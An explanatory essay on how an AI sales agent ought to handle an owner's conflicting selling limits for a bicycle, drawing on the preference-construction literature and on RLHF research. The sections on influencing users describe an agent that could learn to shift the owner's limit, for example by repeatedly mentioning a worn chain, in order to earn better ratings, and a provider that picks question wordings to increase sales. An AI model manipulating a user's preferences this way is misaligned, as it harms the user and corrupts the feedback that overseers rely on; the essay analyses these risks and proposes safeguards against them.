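Suppose the shop has stopped buying used bicycles, and a colleague wants this one and would be no trouble to deal with. The owner's limit now depends only on how much they value keeping the bicycle. The agent asks whether the owner would rather end the week with the bicycle or with various sums of money, and they choose the money once it reaches $120. It then asks for the least they would take to part with the bicycle, and they say $180. They understood both questions and answered sincerely. The colleague offers $150 and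 won't go higher. The sale would leave the owner $30 better off by the first answer and $30 worse off by the second.

The agent can't decide which limit should count by appealing to the owner's true preference, because the two answers are its only evidence of that preference. Slovic wondered in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked.

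The dispute matters little for one bicycle. If a buyer's single final offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300, it has a 70% chance of falling outside the disputed range, where both answers lead to the same decision. Following the wrong answer costs the owner $9 on average. The dispute matters more when the goods are expensive, or when someone who profits from the answer chooses the question.

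### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the disagreement is about what "constructed" means. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010), in *Values and preferences*, point out that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it while choosing. They argue that preferences are always constructed in the first sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. How far they are constructed in the second sense depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

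A limit that an owner works out only when asked is difficult for the agent if it changes with something the owner doesn't care about, such as how the agent phrased the question. An owner could work out a limit from scratch every time and always reach $165, which causes the agent no trouble. Another owner might say $120 in a month when rent is due and $180 in other months, and would defend the reason for the difference.

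### A true value that practice reveals

Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that practice helps people find preferences they already have. If he is right, at most one of the owner's answers is correct. The agent should then let the owner practise on similar decisions, with real consequences, until they make what Plott called "considered choices".

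The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recalls that he and three colleagues tested it and found that violations of standard theory often survived repeated, paid experience. In one experiment with repeated markets, Sugden and his co-authors found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank but preference reversals did not. The gap between the owner's two answers resembles the one between buying and selling prices, so practice might narrow it too. But as the noise auctions showed, practice can also pull people towards an arbitrary price, and someone with one bicycle to sell gets no practice.

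The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to treating rational choices as normal and using psychology only to explain the errors. He drew a comparison with vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the illusion helps explain how they judge distance in general. Similarly, the owner's reluctance to part with the bicycle may inflate their price, but it could also be how they notice that they would miss riding it. An agent that tried to correct for the reluctance as a bias might also discount part of what the bicycle is worth to them.

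In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour but defended keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much. This is a good reason for an economist who wants to explain a market, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to accept $150.

### Letting the owner choose between the answers

Kahneman thought that people can often judge their own conflicting answers. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he wrote that people have preferences about the conditions in which they decide, such as being calm and having time to reflect. He described an informal test using a well-known puzzle about a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash. People who first considered the lost ticket often said they wouldn't buy another, then switched to saying they would buy one when they considered the lost cash. People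 who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman inferred that they trusted the question about cash more.

An agent can easily show the owner both figures and ask which one to use. It should not argue for either, because most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their reversals changed an answer under persuasion.

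Sometimes the owner won't be able to choose between the two limits. Kahneman saw people become "dumbfounded" when he showed them that they had chosen differently depending on whether a problem described lives saved or lives lost. Neither answer seemed truer to them. Sugden doubted that people have a "true self" to consult, and suspected that their views about their true selves also vary with context. An owner might choose the $180 limit after a sunny ride and the $120 limit after a puncture.

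### Judging the procedure

If no value exists before the question, a limit can be justified only by how the owner reached it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade based their proposed "building code" for constructing preferences on this idea. Hill adds that it can be rational not to have a complete and stable ranking of everything one might want, so the agent needn't treat the owner's uncertainty as a defect. She counts some inconsistencies as mistakes, such as preferring a treatment described as curing 80% of people to the same treatment described as failing to cure 20%.

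Two careful procedures can give different limits. Under a code of good interviewing practice, a hurried answer from an owner who forgot the child seat would fail, but both of this owner's answers would pass. Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Reluctance to sell could be a bias to correct or an attachment to respect, and no such code can determine which.

A defender could reply that a code for interviews can narrow the range of limits even if it can't reduce it to a single number, just as building codes rule out unsafe houses without choosing between two sound ones.

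### Acting only where the answers agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a way to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the result. An option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

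Above $180, the owner would sell under either question, so selling is unambiguously better. Below $120, keeping the bicycle is unambiguously better, and between the two prices neither choice is. Bernheim and Rangel therefore replace the usual single figure for adequate compensation with two. In this case, a payment above $180 is clearly enough and a payment below $120 is clearly too little.

Their test for separating options from conditions suits a negotiating agent because it depends on what changes when someone else makes the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which a person chooses and a number they happened to see first both belong partly to the act of choosing. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who comes at midnight will still come at midnight if the agent accepts the offer, so the hour is part of the deal, but the order of the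 agent's questions is not.

Under this approach, the disputed range can grow but never shrink as the agent asks more questions. A third wording might produce a limit of $90 and a fourth $240. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if every conceivable situation counts, choices could be so inconsistent that they are almost useless as a guide. They would let analysts discard choices, preferably for stated and objective reasons, when the situation confused or manipulated people. For instance, the agent could discard the $120 if it had wrongly implied that nobody else wanted the bicycle. But deciding which answers to discard requires standards for good questioning, so this approach still needs something like a building code.

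It also gives the agent no guidance on whether to accept the colleague's $150. The agent has to accept or refuse, but neither counts as a mistake, because the owner would sell if asked one question and refuse if asked the other.

### Keeping the choice open

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that most behavioural economists who make recommendations implicitly assume an "inner rational agent" for which psychology offers no support. He would rather give people opportunities than work out what they really want. The standard he proposed in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) rests on the moral value of opportunity and responsibility, and doesn't require coherent preferences. An agent following it would relay the $150 offer to the owner, who could decide without being bound by either earlier answer.

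In the economic model in *The Opportunity Criterion*, traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and the overall effect of money pumps is benign. That result depends on competition. An owner with a single agent has less protection, because the agent chooses which offers the owner sees and how to describe them.

*Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that Sugden's standard assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any self-constraint. Yet the owner might tell the agent on Monday, "Don't let me go below $180, even if I beg you on Friday." A supporter of the standard could answer that being able to constrain oneself is also an opportunity. But on Friday the agent would still have to choose between two sincere instructions, which is the original problem. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but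 insufficient, because it draws too little on psychology. The proposal also poses a practical difficulty for a negotiating agent, because people delegate partly to avoid considering every offer.

Despite their differences, these positions mostly support the same treatment of the colleague's offer, and none of them allows the agent to pick whichever answer suits it. The agent can treat $120 to $180 as an ask-first range and show the owner both earlier answers along with any offer that falls within it. The owner could also agree beforehand to a rule for when they can't decide or don't want to be asked, such as using the midpoint of $150 as the limit. When the buyer makes one final offer, using the midpoint costs at most $2.25 on average, whichever limit in the range is right.

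### Changing the answers without changing the goal

The agent's designers could also try to influence how the owner answers. Many AI systems learn from people's comparisons of two behaviours, and the software has to assume some model of how people make those comparisons. Researchers usually try to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's answers closer to the model instead. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training.)

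Participants learned a game in which a vehicle earned points by collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost points by moving. They then compared pairs of short paths. Under one model, people prefer the path that earns more points along the way. Under another, they prefer the path with better decisions, even if the reward comes later. People may therefore prefer a detour to pick up coins under the first model but not under the second.

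Showing people each path's score under one of the models moved their choices towards that model, in groups of about 40. Training people to apply a model also moved their choices towards it, in groups of 10. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the first model. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift answers towards the second. In a version of the game with random teleportation, another wording produced a statistically significant shift towards a model the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

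The researchers had given participants their goal and kept the rules for earning points the same throughout, so they could treat the shifts as changes in how people expressed that goal. The bicycle's owner has no assigned score, so if a new wording changed their answer, nobody could tell whether it had changed the owner's preference or the way they expressed it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several models, because each can reveal something the others miss. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. Similarly, if the agent sells the bicycle for $190 on Monday and someone offers $240 on Tuesday, the owner may be disappointed with the result but still think accepting $190 was sensible. An agent that asked only about the result might learn to hold out too long.

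### When changing the user pays

An agent could also learn to influence its user without anyone designing it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each exposure will convert him, although he originally wanted it never to do so.

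A sales agent rewarded for the owner's satisfaction after the sale would have a similar incentive. If the owner starts with a limit of $180, the agent could keep mentioning the worn chain until the owner's limit falls to $120, then sell for $150. The owner would be $30 worse off by the old limit but $30 better off by the new one, and would give the agent a good rating.

Judging the agent by the owner's original limit would remove that incentive, but the agent would then have to keep insisting on $180 even after the owner discovered a crack in the frame. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem "lock-in". They compared eight objectives for AI agents and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious.

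One of their own proposals allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI system. If the owner would otherwise keep the bicycle, the agent could sell only for $180 or more, because the version of the owner with the $180 limit would object to anything less. This protects the owner from an agent that talks them down. But if $120 was the better limit, the rule costs the owner $9 on average, the same as any other $60 error in the limit.

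Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence unavoidable, since asking about a preference already helps to form it, and propose limits on it instead. One of their five constraints compares people's expected preferences under the AI system with those under some baseline. If *Δ(t)* is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

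Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Here *B* caps the total influence and *δ* caps how much can occur at once. Suppose similar owners give an average limit of $150 on a plain written form and $135 after talking to the agent. A single measurement then shows a $15 shift, which would exceed a $10 cap.

The baseline is hard to choose because the written form has its own wording, and staying close to an arbitrary starting point doesn't make a limit right. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the caps for others to set, and acknowledge that these are partly value judgments. Another of their constraints, that an AI system should not increase the factual errors on which people base their preferences, is easier to apply. Under it, the agent must not say that the colleague is the last likely buyer unless it has good reason to think so.

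### Who gains from a low limit

The company that provides the agent may have a financial reason to influence the limit. Suppose it earns money only when the bicycle sells, and each buyer again makes one final offer between $100 and $300. The table shows the company's average earnings under three kinds of fee.

| What the company charges | Owner's limit is $120 | Owner's limit is $180 |
|---|---|---|
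| $10 for each sale | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| 5% of the sale price | $9.45 | $7.20 |
| 10% of the amount above the owner's limit | $8.10 | $3.60 |

The company earns more from the lower limit in every case. When its fee is a percentage of the price, it gains something from a higher price, but less than it loses from the sales that a higher limit prevents. The third fee gives the company the strongest incentive to get a low limit from the owner, because a low limit is easier to beat. That fee might still seem the fairest, because the company earns nothing unless it beats the owner's limit.

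A company that runs a buyer's agent and is paid per purchase has the reverse incentive, because it gains from a high maximum. A company that runs agents on both sides gains from lowering the seller's limit and raising the buyer's. But a company that charges sellers for each week an item stays listed would gain from a high limit, because the bicycle would take longer to sell. With a monthly subscription, the company's income depends less on any one sale. It still wants satisfied users, though, and negotiators tend to feel better about a deal when they compare it with a low minimum.

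If the company tests two wordings and keeps the one that leads to more completed sales, it will end up with the question that produced $120, even if nobody there intends this. The owner may not lose, because $120 may be the limit they would endorse on reflection. But the company would have chosen the question for its effect on sales, which gives the owner no reason to trust the answer.

### Disclosure, defaults and a second question

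The agent could disclose the fee by saying, "My provider earns $10 if this sells." The owner would then know about the motive, but not how far the question has moved their limit. People also seem to be poor at noticing such influence, judging by the experiment with causal-inference practitioners. It would be more useful to disclose the owner's answers: "You chose the money at $120, but told me your minimum was $180. What should I do about offers in between?"

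The agent also needs a default in case the owner doesn't reply, and no default is neutral. Accepting $150 treats the $120 as binding, and refusing treats the $180 as binding. If the owner was content afterwards, that would not show which was right. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but she might have been just as content with a more generous plan if she had started with one.

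When the provider earns money from sales, refusing is probably the better default. The owner keeps the bicycle and can sell it later, though perhaps not to this buyer, and the provider doesn't profit from the owner's silence. An owner who badly needs the cash could choose the opposite default in advance.

Asking the question in a second way offers more protection, because the provider can no longer set the limit by picking one convenient wording. The agent would have to ask every user both questions and keep both answers. A coin flip could decide which question comes first, and an outside auditor could check whether the order changes the average limit.
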